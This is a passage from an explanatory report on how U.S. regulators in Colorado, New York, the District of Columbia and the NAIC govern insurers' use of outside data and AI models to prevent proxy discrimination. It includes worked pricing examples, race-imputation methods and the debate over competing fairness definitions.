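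### Colorado passes a statute

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 21-169* (Colorado General Assembly, 2021) on July 6, 2021. It covers more activities than New York's letters do: marketing, underwriting, pricing, reimbursement, claims management and utilization management, in which a health insurer reviews whether treatment is necessary. Title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies are exempt, but the law protects small firms that pay $10,000 a year or less for business owners' or general liability policies. Colorado also has a separate, general law on automated decisions, whose draft rules have a start date of January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the draft rules leave businesses too little time.

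The statute forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, color, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, gender expression, or national or ethnic origin. Its more unusual provisions concern what it calls external consumer data and information sources, or ECDIS. These include credit scores, social media habits, location, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. Unfair discrimination includes any use of ECDIS, or of a model that draws on them, that meets three conditions:

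1. The data or model correlates with a protected trait.
2. Using it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
3. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," which includes losses and underwriting costs.

The definition starts with disparate impact and then exempts whatever part of the gap the insurer's costs justify. That part is hard to measure. The credit scores in the Federal Trade Commission's study of car insurance, for example, would satisfy conditions 1 and 2. They raised African Americans' predicted claims costs by 10%, of which 1.1 percentage points were a proxy effect, and one reading of the Colorado statute is that the 1.1 points are the forbidden excess. But the legislators did not define "reasonable", so an insurer could argue that a gap of that size is reasonable, and a consumer advocate could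 argue that a correlation nobody can explain is not.

Life insurers need not test medical or family history that has a direct actuarial relationship to mortality, and no insurer has to test its long-established underwriting practices, unless it combines this information with ECDIS in a model. Whether the testing provisions apply therefore depends on the source of the data, not the type of model. A simple formula that includes a credit score would be covered, while a large neural network trained entirely on an insurer's own claims records would not, although the general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply.

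The legislature left the details of testing to the insurance commissioner, who has to write rules "for specific types of insurance, by insurance practice." Before making rules for any type of insurance, the commissioner must hold public meetings with insurers, agents and consumer representatives, and must consider whether the rules would affect insurers' solvency. With six practices and several major types of insurance to cover, writing the rules was likely to take years. The statute set January 1, 2023, as the earliest date any rule could take effect, but set no deadline. Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race or any other protected trait, so most would have to test for discrimination without knowing which customers belong to which group.

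The Consumer Federation of America (2021), an advocacy group, welcomed the law, saying Colorado "now has the tools it needs to end discrimination" in car insurance.

### Regulation 10-1-1: governing the models

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance underwriting. It opened public meetings in February 2022 and surveyed life insurers about their controls. It then split the work into two regulations, one on how insurers govern their models and another on how they test them, as its officials explained to other states' regulators in *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023).

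The Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft governance rule in February 2023. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and said the level of detail appeared unworkable, according to Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The Division revised the draft, then adopted it as Regulation 10-1-1 on September 21, 2023. The regulation took effect on November 14. The Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) is now in force.

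A life insurer that buys a risk score based on applicants' credit and court records must list the score in an inventory with its version, purpose and outputs, and explain any material change. It must document how it chose the vendor. It must also monitor the model for drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when applicants or data come to differ from those used to build the model. A group from departments such as legal, actuarial, underwriting and data science handles this work. Senior managers set the strategy, and the board or one of its committees oversees the framework. If the score counts against an applicant, the insurer must provide the information they need "to take meaningful action."

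The insurer is responsible for meeting these requirements even if the vendor will not show it how the score works. The vendor may send documents directly to the Division to avoid revealing trade secrets to the insurer.

Every year the insurer files a compliance report that includes the title and qualifications of each person responsible. An officer must sign the report to attest that the company complies. If it does not, the company must submit a plan to correct the problems. Insurers that use no ECDIS file an attestation saying so. Violations can lead to civil penalties, orders to stop a practice, or the loss of a license. The report must address 13 components of the framework in no more than ten pages, so officials will usually learn little about any one model unless they ask for the underlying documents, as the regulation allows.

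On August 20, 2025, the Division adopted amendments extending the regulation to private car insurance and health benefit plans, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

| | Individual life insurance | Private car insurance and health benefit plans |
|---|---|---|
| Governance rule takes effect | November 14, 2023 | October 15, 2025 |
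| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First full annual report due | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Testing rule | Draft published September 2023 | No draft as of April 2025 for cars |

For car insurers, ECDIS now expressly include telematics, the driving data that a phone or in-car device sends to the insurer. All three types of insurer must also ensure that their outside data are credible, relevant and appropriate for the purpose. The regulation still does not cover home insurance, although the statute does.

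Health insurers must make a medical provider ultimately responsible for any decision to deny or modify a request for treatment if ECDIS, or a model using them, informed the decision. The regulation does not count a patient's medical records as ECDIS, so a program that recommends denials from medical records alone would appear to fall outside both this requirement and the rest of the regulation.

### Many protected traits, but a framework for race

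The regulation also covers fewer grounds of discrimination than the statute, which names nine. The regulation requires a framework designed to determine whether an insurer's data and models may cause unfair discrimination "with respect to race."

The Division's draft amendment in the spring of 2025 would have removed that limit by leaving out the reference to race, extending the framework to religion, sex, disability and the other traits. Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the change would affect only governance, because the Division had not indicated that it would test for more than race and ethnicity. The version adopted in August kept the limit.

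A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Analysts can estimate race, imperfectly, from a person's name and address, but they have no comparable way to infer religion or sexual orientation for large groups of customers. That would not explain why sex is omitted, since life insurers routinely record it. The regulation requires insurers to adopt principles for preventing unfair discrimination in general, and the statutory ban still covers every trait. But an insurer can comply with the framework's central requirement without checking whether its model disadvantages people with disabilities.

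### The test that never arrived

The Division published its draft testing rule for life insurance in late September 2023, a few days after adopting the governance rule. The draft would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity and look for gaps in approvals and premiums. An outside variable that contributed to a significant gap would have counted as unfairly discriminatory. The Division planned for insurers to report their first results in 2024.

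When the first annual reports came due, there was still no final rule on testing. Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to describe the testing they have done under the Division's requirements, and life insurers asked what they should write. On October 18, 2024, the Division issued Bulletin B-10.004, which excused them from that part of the report. A year later, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The Division wrote that it would expect later reports to describe testing.

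The Division dropped that deadline less than eight months later, when it reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. The first full reports from car and health insurers were due three weeks after that. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary for compliance staff, explains that the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a testing rule for it. The Division does not appear to have adopted any such rule by early December 2026. The life insurers' reports due that month were therefore the third annual set without a description of testing.

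The gap also affects remediation. Regulation 10-1-1 calls for insurers to remediate unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division." Until those requirements exist, nothing can trigger the duty as worded. The Division could still act under the statute's general ban, but it would have to show unfair discrimination without an agreed method for measuring it. New York, by contrast, has asked insurers since July 2024 to assess their models for discrimination, though its letter is not binding.

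### Why the rule stalled

The 2025 bulletin gives no reason for the delay, and the Division, insurers and consumer groups do not seem to have fully explained it in public. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, officials said in 2022 that they did not regard January 2023 as a hard deadline and wanted to be thorough because they were ahead of other states. By March 2024, the Division was working on life, car and health insurance at the same time. Jason Lapham, a deputy commissioner, said that each would probably follow its own timetable and that the Division would start nothing else until it had worked through all three, as Morgan (2024) reported in *Colorado gears up to add AI regulations for health insurance*.

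Insurers objected to the substance. The ACLI wrote an alternative testing rule for life insurance, and the Division held a meeting about it on September 3, 2024. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024), which supported the aim of preventing unfair discrimination, was still commenting on the ACLI draft nine days later. The Division issued its first waiver about five weeks after that. In September 2025, Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) still referred readers to the ACLI's version.

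This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that disagreement over how to test caused much of the delay in life insurance. Car insurance was at an earlier stage. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) shows that in April 2025 the Division was still consulting on what data to request from insurers so that it could develop a test. Because the legislature required each type of insurance to be handled separately, a solution for life insurance would not have settled the matter for car insurance.

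### What changed inside insurers

There is little evidence of how either state's requirements have changed insurers' behavior. Colorado's survey of life insurers before the governance rule provides a rough baseline. It found wide differences in preparedness, with some companies already considering the kind of testing the statute envisaged and others still developing basic controls. Lapham told Government Technology in 2023 that it was unclear how deeply insurers were using nontraditional data. The Division does not appear to have published a follow-up survey.

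Record-keeping has probably improved, because an officer who has to sign an attestation has good reason to find out which models the company uses, and insurers must now have an inventory ready if the Division asks for it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine predicted that Colorado's rules would make actuaries work more closely with compliance, legal and data science teams, and suggested that insurers operating in several states build frameworks that can accommodate different standards. This forecast concerns paperwork and staffing, and does not establish that any insurer has dropped a data source or charged anyone a different price.

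Colorado's statute treats everything insurers submit under it as trade secrets, exempt from open-records requests and inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish aggregated or anonymized data but does not have to. The legislature also required the Division of Insurance to report each year on any changes in insurance rates that resulted from the law. That requirement expired on July 1, 2025, before the Division had adopted a testing rule for any type of insurance.

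## How proxy discrimination is defined and tested

To test a model for proxy discrimination, an analyst has to separate what a variable indicates about a customer's risk from what it indicates about the customer's race or sex. Most insurers do not record race, so the analyst usually has to estimate it. Researchers have worked on both problems since at least the 2000s. Regulators in Colorado, New York and the District of Columbia have each proposed or tried a method, and they disagree about what an insurer should have to prove.

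### Why removing a trait does not remove its effect

Prince and Schwarcz warn that a model trained without a predictive trait will rely on substitutes for it. This happens because training gives more weight to every variable correlated with the missing trait, since each one now supplies some of the missing information. If the insurer then removes the most obvious substitute, the weight shifts to the next best one, and a model with thousands of variables nearly always has another.

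Redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods, was deliberate. An insurer that uses a machine-learning model may discriminate in a similar way without knowing it. Its staff may lack the expertise to interpret the model, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. Staff may also see that a variable raises prices without knowing why it predicts claims. For these reasons, Prince and Schwarcz consider bans on obvious proxies ineffective. They see more promise in requiring insurers to collect data on protected traits or to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

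### Three prices for the same driver

The actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich worked out a formula for isolating that power. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out three prices. Here Y is a customer's claims, X is the permitted variables and D is the protected trait.

- **Best-estimate price:** μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]. This is the expected claims cost given everything, including the trait. It is the most accurate price, but it discriminates directly.
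- **Unawareness price:** the sum over all groups d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x). This is what an insurer gets by leaving the trait out of the data. P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with variables x belongs to group d.
- **Discrimination-free price:** the sum over all groups d of μ(x, d) × P(d). The weights are now each group's share of all customers, so they are the same whatever x is.

Suppose an insurer covers 500 women and 500 men. The law forbids it to price by sex, and the only variable it may use is car size. Of the women, 400 drive small cars and 100 drive large ones, and the numbers are reversed for the men. Expected claims in a small car are $400 for a woman and $600 for a man, and a large car adds $100 for either.

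Women make up 80% of small-car drivers, so the unawareness price for a small car is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600, or $440. For a large car it is 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 700, or $660. The discrimination-free price uses the 50–50 split of women and men among all customers for both cars, which gives 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600, or $500, for a small car and $600 for a large one.

| Pricing rule | Small car | Large car | Average woman pays | Average man pays |
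|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $400 (women), $600 (men) | $500 (women), $700 (men) | $420 | $680 |
| Unawareness | $440 | $660 | $484 | $616 |
| Discrimination-free | $500 | $600 | $520 | $580 |

Suppose an insurer leaves sex out of its pricing and charges $220 more for a large car, although a large car adds only $100 to anyone's expected claims. The insurer charges the other $120 because drivers of large cars are more likely to be men, who have higher expected claims. This is why *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) concludes that "fairness through unawareness", or ignoring the protected characteristic, discriminates indirectly.

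According to *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), proxy discrimination in this sense occurs only if the trait affects expected claims and the permitted variables help predict the trait. If men and women with the same car had the same expected claims, or if car size did not help predict sex, the unawareness price and the discrimination-free price would be the same.

To calculate μ(x, d), the insurer needs to know which past customers were women and which were men, so it must collect the trait in order to stop pricing by it. The discrimination-free prices happen to cover total claims of $550,000 in this example, but they may not when the trait matters more for some cars than others. An actuary can then choose weights other than the groups' shares so that the prices cover total claims.

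### Estimating race from a name and an address

When an insurer has no record of race, analysts often use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines a person's surname s, first name f and area of residence g to estimate the probability that they belong to racial group r:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the same product summed over all groups)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually taken from census tables. The second is the share of the group with that first name. The third is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area.

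The customer in this example and the inputs below are invented. The customer has a surname that is slightly more common among Black Americans and lives in a mostly White neighborhood.

| Group | Share of people with her surname | Her first name, per 10,000 in group | Residents of her area, per million in group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.42 | 8 | 10 | 33.60 | 71.3% |
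| Black | 0.54 | 12 | 2 | 12.96 | 27.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.03 | 4 | 4 | 0.48 | 1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.01 | 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.2% |

Based on her names alone, the probability that she is Black would be 65%. Adding her address makes White the most likely group, so an analyst who assigns each person to a single group on that basis would record her as White. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG, an older version of the method that doesn't use first names, often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods as White.

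The formula also assumes that, within a racial group, a person's name gives no information about where they live. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near one another.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared BIFSG's labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The method was right for 81% of voters, but its errors were very unevenly distributed.

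| Voter's own answer | Labeled correctly | Labeled White by mistake | Share of people with this label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | n/a | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 41% | 20% |

### What the errors do to a measured gap

Mislabeling drivers' race mixes the groups, which shrinks the measured price gap between them. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 more than everyone else. With North Carolina's error rates, 74% of the people labeled Black are Black, so that group's average is $74 above what non-Black drivers pay. About 11% of the people labeled White are also Black, so that group's average is about $11 above the same baseline. The analyst would measure a gap of about $63 instead of $100.

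Errors in BIFSG race labels are related to prices, so an analyst can't correct for them by assuming they only blur the difference between groups. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. When they grouped voters by self-reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than White voters'. Blurring alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with BIFSG labels was $3.42.

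BIFSG infers race partly from neighborhood, which also affected the premiums. The method tends to label White residents of mostly Black areas as Black, and Black residents of mostly White areas as White, so its labels partly reflect how high premiums are in a person's ZIP code. The North Carolina data probably exaggerate this effect, because the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. The result still shows that BIFSG can overstate a racial gap as well as hide one.

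Loan data support the same conclusion. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) tested seven methods of inferring race on 267,212 pandemic relief loans whose borrowers had reported their race, and compared how often each group borrowed from online "fintech" lenders. BIFSG classified individuals most accurately, but it overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40% and reversed the direction of the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. A regulator who chose a method for its accuracy with individuals could therefore mismeasure disparities between groups.

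A newer method, BIRDiE, adjusts the estimated gap itself. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard approach is biased unless the outcome is independent of race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. BIRDiE instead requires that surname not help predict the outcome among people of the same race and location. In the loan data, its estimates came close to the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They were less accurate for Asian borrowers, probably because their surnames indicate national origin, which is linked to economic outcomes.

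Xin and colleagues suggest avoiding guesswork about demographics where possible. A trusted third party could hold the data and run the tests without revealing anyone's race to the insurer.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

In 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance turned these ideas into a draft procedure, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The draft has since stalled, but it remains the most detailed test that an American insurance regulator has proposed. It would apply to life insurers that use ECDIS, the outside data covered by the state's 2021 statute, in underwriting. An insurer would first use BIFSG to sort everyone who had applied since it began using ECDIS into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander (API), and White.

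The insurer would then run two regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

1. **Approvals.** A logistic regression, used for yes-or-no outcomes, compares approval rates for Hispanic, Black and API applicants with those for White applicants. A gap leads to further testing if it is statistically significant (a p-value below .05) and amounts to at least five percentage points.
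2. **Premiums.** A linear regression compares the premium per $1,000 of coverage. A gap leads to further testing if it is statistically significant and the premium is at least 5% higher.

The wording does not make clear whether the 5% is the gap between two groups or a group's distance from the average for all policies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) treats it as a gap equal to 5% of the average price.

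In both regressions, the insurer could adjust for only five factors: policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. Health was not one of them, so a group with more diabetes might show a gap unrelated to outside data. The Division used a follow-up test to check whether outside data contributed to a gap.

In the follow-up, the insurer would run the failed regression twice with all its underwriting variables, including medical information. The second run would add each applicant's estimated race. If the coefficient on any ECDIS variable (its weight in the regression) differed between the two runs, the variable and any model using it would count as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to begin remediation immediately. It would report its results every April, starting in 2024.

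### An invented insurer takes the test

Suppose Larkspur Life has received 40,000 applications since it began using home ownership data and a vendor's risk score based on credit and court records. BIFSG labels 28,000 applicants White, 7,000 Hispanic, 3,000 Black and 2,000 API. After adjusting for the five permitted factors, Larkspur finds these differences from White applicants:

| Group | Approval rate | Result | Premium per $1,000 (average $2.00) | Result |
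|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7 points lower, p < .001 | Further testing | $0.06 higher (3%), p = .01 | Stop |
| Hispanic | 3 points lower, p < .001 | Stop | $0.12 higher (6%), p < .001 | Further testing |
| API | 0.5 points higher, p = .41 | Stop | $0.01 lower, p = .60 | Stop |

Larkspur must now examine its variables in both regressions. These are some of the results for approvals:

| Variable | Coefficient without race | Coefficient with race | Consequence |
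|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's risk score (ECDIS) | −0.500 | −0.420 | Unfairly discriminatory |
| Home ownership (ECDIS) | 0.200 | 0.199 | Unfairly discriminatory |
| Prescription history (traditional) | −0.800 | −0.700 | None |

Home ownership fails because its coefficient changes by half a percent. Almost any variable's coefficient will change slightly when an analyst adds another variable to a regression, so on a literal reading nearly every outside data source would fail at this stage. The coefficient for prescription history changes far more, but that variable passes because the draft penalizes only ECDIS.

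The follow-up test has a deeper problem, because it examines the insurer's decisions rather than its customers' claims. In the car example, the unawareness price depends only on car size. Regressing those prices on car size gives a coefficient of $220 for a large car. Adding the driver's sex leaves the coefficient unchanged, so the test does not detect the proxy. Regressing claims on car size would reveal it, because adding sex would reduce the coefficient from $220 to $100. For this reason, the Federal Trade Commission used claims in its 2007 study of credit scores.

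In practice, Larkspur's coefficients would probably change anyway, because a simple regression only approximates an insurer's rules. But the changes would partly reflect how poor the approximation was. An insurer with a simple pricing formula could pass the test while one with a complicated formula failed, even if both relied equally on proxies.

The first stage can also miss disparities. If only 60 of Larkspur's applicants had been labeled Black, the same seven-point difference would have had a p-value of about .13, and testing would have stopped for lack of data. The approval test also compares only acceptances and denials, so an applicant counts as approved even if the risk score excludes them from accelerated underwriting and they get a policy only after a blood test.

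The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) presented its alternative in June 2024. According to Xin and colleagues, it gave insurers more choice over outcomes, adjustment factors and methods of estimating race. It also adjusted for the output of the insurer's model, which is the change that would matter most to Larkspur. If Larkspur's risk score accounts for the whole seven-point gap, Black and White applicants with the same score have the same chance of approval, and the adjusted results show no gap. The ACLI's version would test whether Larkspur treats applicants with the same score equally, but not whether the score itself is a proxy for race.

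### New York's search for a better alternative

New York's Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024 follows the logic of a disparate impact case. An insurer first checks whether its outside data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If so, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The letter sets no numerical thresholds. Xin and colleagues note that the state does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected traits but allows them to infer group membership by accepted statistical methods.

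Larkspur would reach the second step because of its seven-point gap. It might show that the risk score predicts deaths and offer a reason, such as a link between financial stress and poor health. It would then have to try alternatives. If a score without court records predicted deaths almost as well and cut the gap to four points, Larkspur should switch.

Colorado's draft had neither of these last two steps. If a variable failed the follow-up test, the insurer could not defend it by showing that it predicted deaths. The insurer also had no duty to look for a better model if its gaps stayed below the thresholds. New York's approach deals more directly with the choices an insurer faces, but it depends heavily on how hard the insurer searches. The search can also find no better model, as the Federal Trade Commission's did for credit scores.

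### The District of Columbia measures a whole market

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) ran its own test and released the results on November 19, 2024 (DISB, *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study*, 2024). It required every car insurer in the District to submit data for 2019 to 2021 and hired ORCAA, an auditing firm that had also helped Colorado implement its statute, to analyze them. ORCAA used BIFSG to infer race and studied policies covering one driver and one vehicle, which made up 64% of the market.

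DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* reports average annual premiums of $1,031 for Black drivers, $849 for Hispanic drivers, $722 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers and $705 for White drivers. The $326 gap between Black and White drivers fell only to $271 after adjustment for factors including age, driving record, sex, marital status, coverage limits and vehicle age.

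The department could also match premiums to losses for about 238,000 policies from 2019 and 2020.

| Inferred group | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| API | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as White drivers, but their losses were 2.38 times as high. Under the cost-based standard of insurance law, these figures do not suggest that insurers overcharged Black drivers as a group. But because they are group averages, they cannot show whether a careful Black driver with a poor credit score paid too much, or whether a rating factor worked as a proxy for race.

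DISB did not collect credit scores or data on homeownership discounts, so it could not say how much of the $271 they explained. It also set no limit for an acceptable gap. It proposed to call premiums "racially equitable" if the difference between groups was small enough after adjusting for "allowed factors." A factor could qualify if it had a rational explanation or no strong expected correlation with race. In future, a factor might also qualify if its value in predicting claims outweighed its role as a proxy, under a "balancing test" that the department has not yet designed. To design it, the department would have to settle the question that Colorado's legislators left open with the word "reasonable."

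### Actuarial justification or equal outcomes

Insurers and consumer advocates both cited the District's results in support of their positions. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry quickly presented them as proof that pricing was neither unfairly discriminatory nor based on race. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, called the methodology flawed and argued that matching rates to risk "promotes fairness." In the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), the group's Douglas Heller wanted the District to act on the premium gap, noting that it requires all drivers to carry insurance.

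NAMIC is right that insurers do not use race in pricing, but the unawareness price shows that leaving race out does not rule out proxy discrimination. The loss data are a much better defense. DISB responded that it had no evidence that Black drivers were riskier behind the wheel. It suggested that wealthier drivers may pay for small repairs themselves, park off the street and drive on better roads. If so, the higher losses would be due less to how people drive, but insurers would still have to pay the claims.

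Actuarial bodies have taken a more cautious position than the insurers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *P/C Equity & Fairness Committee Comments to DISB* (2023) supported the study but raised practical concerns. The Academy's *Comment Letter to DISB on their Review of Automobile Insurance* urged the department to account for differences between companies' rating algorithms and to use policies from before, during and after the height of the pandemic. The department addressed the first point by reducing driving records to three categories that fitted every insurer's data, which lost detail. It met the second only in part because its data ended in 2021.

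Even an allowed factor may reflect racial bias. Canadian Underwriter's *Why these four P&C rating factors may be racially biased* reports that Casualty Actuarial Society researchers found that racially biased policies and practices may affect credit scores, location, homeownership and motor vehicle records. DISB treated driving record as a legitimate reason for higher premiums, but acknowledged that unequal enforcement might explain some of the differences. If the police stop Black drivers more often for the same driving, adjusting for violations hides part of the disparity the department wanted to measure.

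The dispute is partly about which definition of fairness the law should adopt, and the main definitions conflict. Demographic parity requires groups to have the same average premium. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among customers who are alike on a list of legitimate factors. Predictive parity requires that customers who pay the same price have the same pattern of claims, whatever their group.

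None of the three prices in the car example satisfies demographic parity, since men pay more under all of them. Charging everyone $550 would satisfy it. Insuring women costs $420 on average and insuring men costs $680, so men would have to pay more under any prices that matched costs equally well for both groups. Demographic parity and predictive parity are therefore incompatible whenever the groups' average costs differ.

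Whether a price satisfies conditional demographic parity depends on which factors count as legitimate. If car size does, the unawareness price passes, because men and women with the same car pay the same. A proxy test on claims would still find that $120 of the $220 surcharge was a charge for sex. The discrimination-free price removes that charge, but men still pay $60 more on average because more of them drive large cars, so a consumer group that wants equal outcomes would still object.

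Competition gives insurers another reason to resist equal outcomes. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that under demographic parity, lower-risk customers subsidize higher-risk ones and may leave as a result. Ireland's private health insurers charge uniform premiums within each plan, but the market depends on a scheme that evens out risk among insurers.

The same pressure applies to discrimination-free prices. Suppose one car insurer adopts them while a rival keeps the unawareness price. Small-car drivers leave for the rival, which charges them $440 instead of $500. Large-car drivers switch to the first insurer to pay $600 instead of $660, and it loses $60 on each of them because they cost $660 on average. An insurer is therefore unlikely to adopt these prices unless a regulator requires its competitors to do the same.

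### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has improved the statistics of fairness testing without settling which kind of fairness to enforce. Huang and Hooker identified a basic error in the usual tests, which treat the part of a price that a standard regression can't explain as random noise. A pricing algorithm normally gives the same customer the same price every time, so the unexplained part reflects rules the regression missed. The usual measures of uncertainty can therefore be too large or too small, by a factor of up to 2.6 in Huang and Hooker's data.

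The error is worse when an analyst compares a variable's coefficient before and after adding race. The variance of the difference is Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b), where a and b are the two estimated coefficients. Analysts normally omit the last term. Both estimates come from the same prices and usually rise and fall together, so omitting it overstates the uncertainty and hides real differences.

Huang and Hooker reanalyzed the quotes ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois car insurers. After adjusting for average claims costs and for whether a ZIP code was in Chicago, they found that every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in mostly minority ZIP codes. The usual proxy test flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, the change in the coefficient was statistically significant for all 34, although one passage in the paper gives the number as 17. For 16 insurers, the change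 also exceeded the 10% minimum the researchers had chosen.

The authors present this as an illustration, since the data cover one hypothetical driver and classify ZIP codes instead of people. Their proxy test is also limited, like Colorado's, because it uses prices instead of claims. A change in a variable's coefficient shows that the variable had absorbed part of the racial difference in prices. This is weaker evidence than showing that the variable predicts claims only by standing in for race.

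Huang and Hooker's proposal for deciding which insurers pass may be more useful to regulators. Under Colorado's draft, an insurer would pass unless the data proved a gap. Huang and Hooker would require the insurer to show that any gap is within the permitted limit, and would add a third verdict, "insufficient information," for when the data cannot settle the matter. With 60 Black applicants, Larkspur would get that verdict and have to collect more data.

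Other researchers have proposed new ways to set prices instead of new tests. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses how to calculate the discrimination-free price when the insurer has only privacy-protected data on the protected trait. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) seeks a premium that barely responds to that trait. In its numerical example, the riskiest customers pay more than the best-estimate price for either sex. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats fairness as a continuum between charging each person their own expected cost and sharing costs equally, and limits how far premiums may vary within a risk class. A legislature could in principle choose a point on that continuum, which would make the subsidy from one group to another explicit.

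*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) still lists avoiding proxy discrimination and achieving equality between groups as separate goals. An insurer that meets either goal in its cost model may not meet it in its prices. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that price optimization and customers' responses can undo a fairness constraint after actuaries have applied it. A regulator would therefore need an insurer's claims data to identify a proxy, and its final premiums to check whether the proxy affects what customers pay.

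## The NAIC model bulletin and its spread, 2023 to 2026

While Colorado tried to agree on a test for discrimination, the states working through the NAIC adopted a model bulletin without one in December 2023. The bulletin describes how insurers should manage their AI systems and what records they should be able to show an examiner. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued it in their own names.

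### The principles of 2020

The NAIC adopted a set of AI principles in August 2020, based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They cover fairness and ethical use, accountability, compliance with the law, transparency, and the safety and security of AI systems. After long discussion, the working group responsible for the principles, chaired by North Dakota insurance commissioner Jon Godfread, included a call for insurers to take proactive steps to avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes. Fifteen states voted for the text in June 2020 and one abstained, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group Adopts Principles for AI* (2020).

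The NAIC also surveyed insurers about their use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarizes four surveys from 2021 to 2025. Among the insurers surveyed, 88% of car insurers, 84% of health insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI or machine learning. These shares overstate actual use because they include companies with only a prototype, and the surveys covered mainly larger insurers.

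### Why regulators chose a bulletin

A committee of 15 states, chaired by Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, presented a draft of the bulletin on June 29, 2023. The full NAIC adopted the final text on December 4, after two rounds of public comment. A model law would have taken far longer, because each state's legislature would have had to pass it. *Switching Sides* (Hilton 2025) reports that Birrane wanted to "put a stake in the ground" and show insurers and the federal government that state regulators were on top of AI.

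The commissioners had to agree on the content, so the drafters left out proxy discrimination, which the 2020 principles had urged insurers to avoid. Birrane told Hilton that the commissioners would not have adopted a bulletin that addressed it, because "there is a fundamental disagreement among regulators as to that concept."

The document was also limited in what it could do, because a bulletin can only interpret existing law. NCOIL, an association of state legislators, insisted on this in its comments on the draft, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Industry trades, consumer advocates, find fault with NAIC draft model on AI*. The draft defined "bias" as differential treatment that leaves a person or group favored or unfavored. NCOIL's general counsel, Will Melofchik, replied that insurers are supposed to treat people differently according to risk, and that the word "bias" does not appear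 in the insurance codes.

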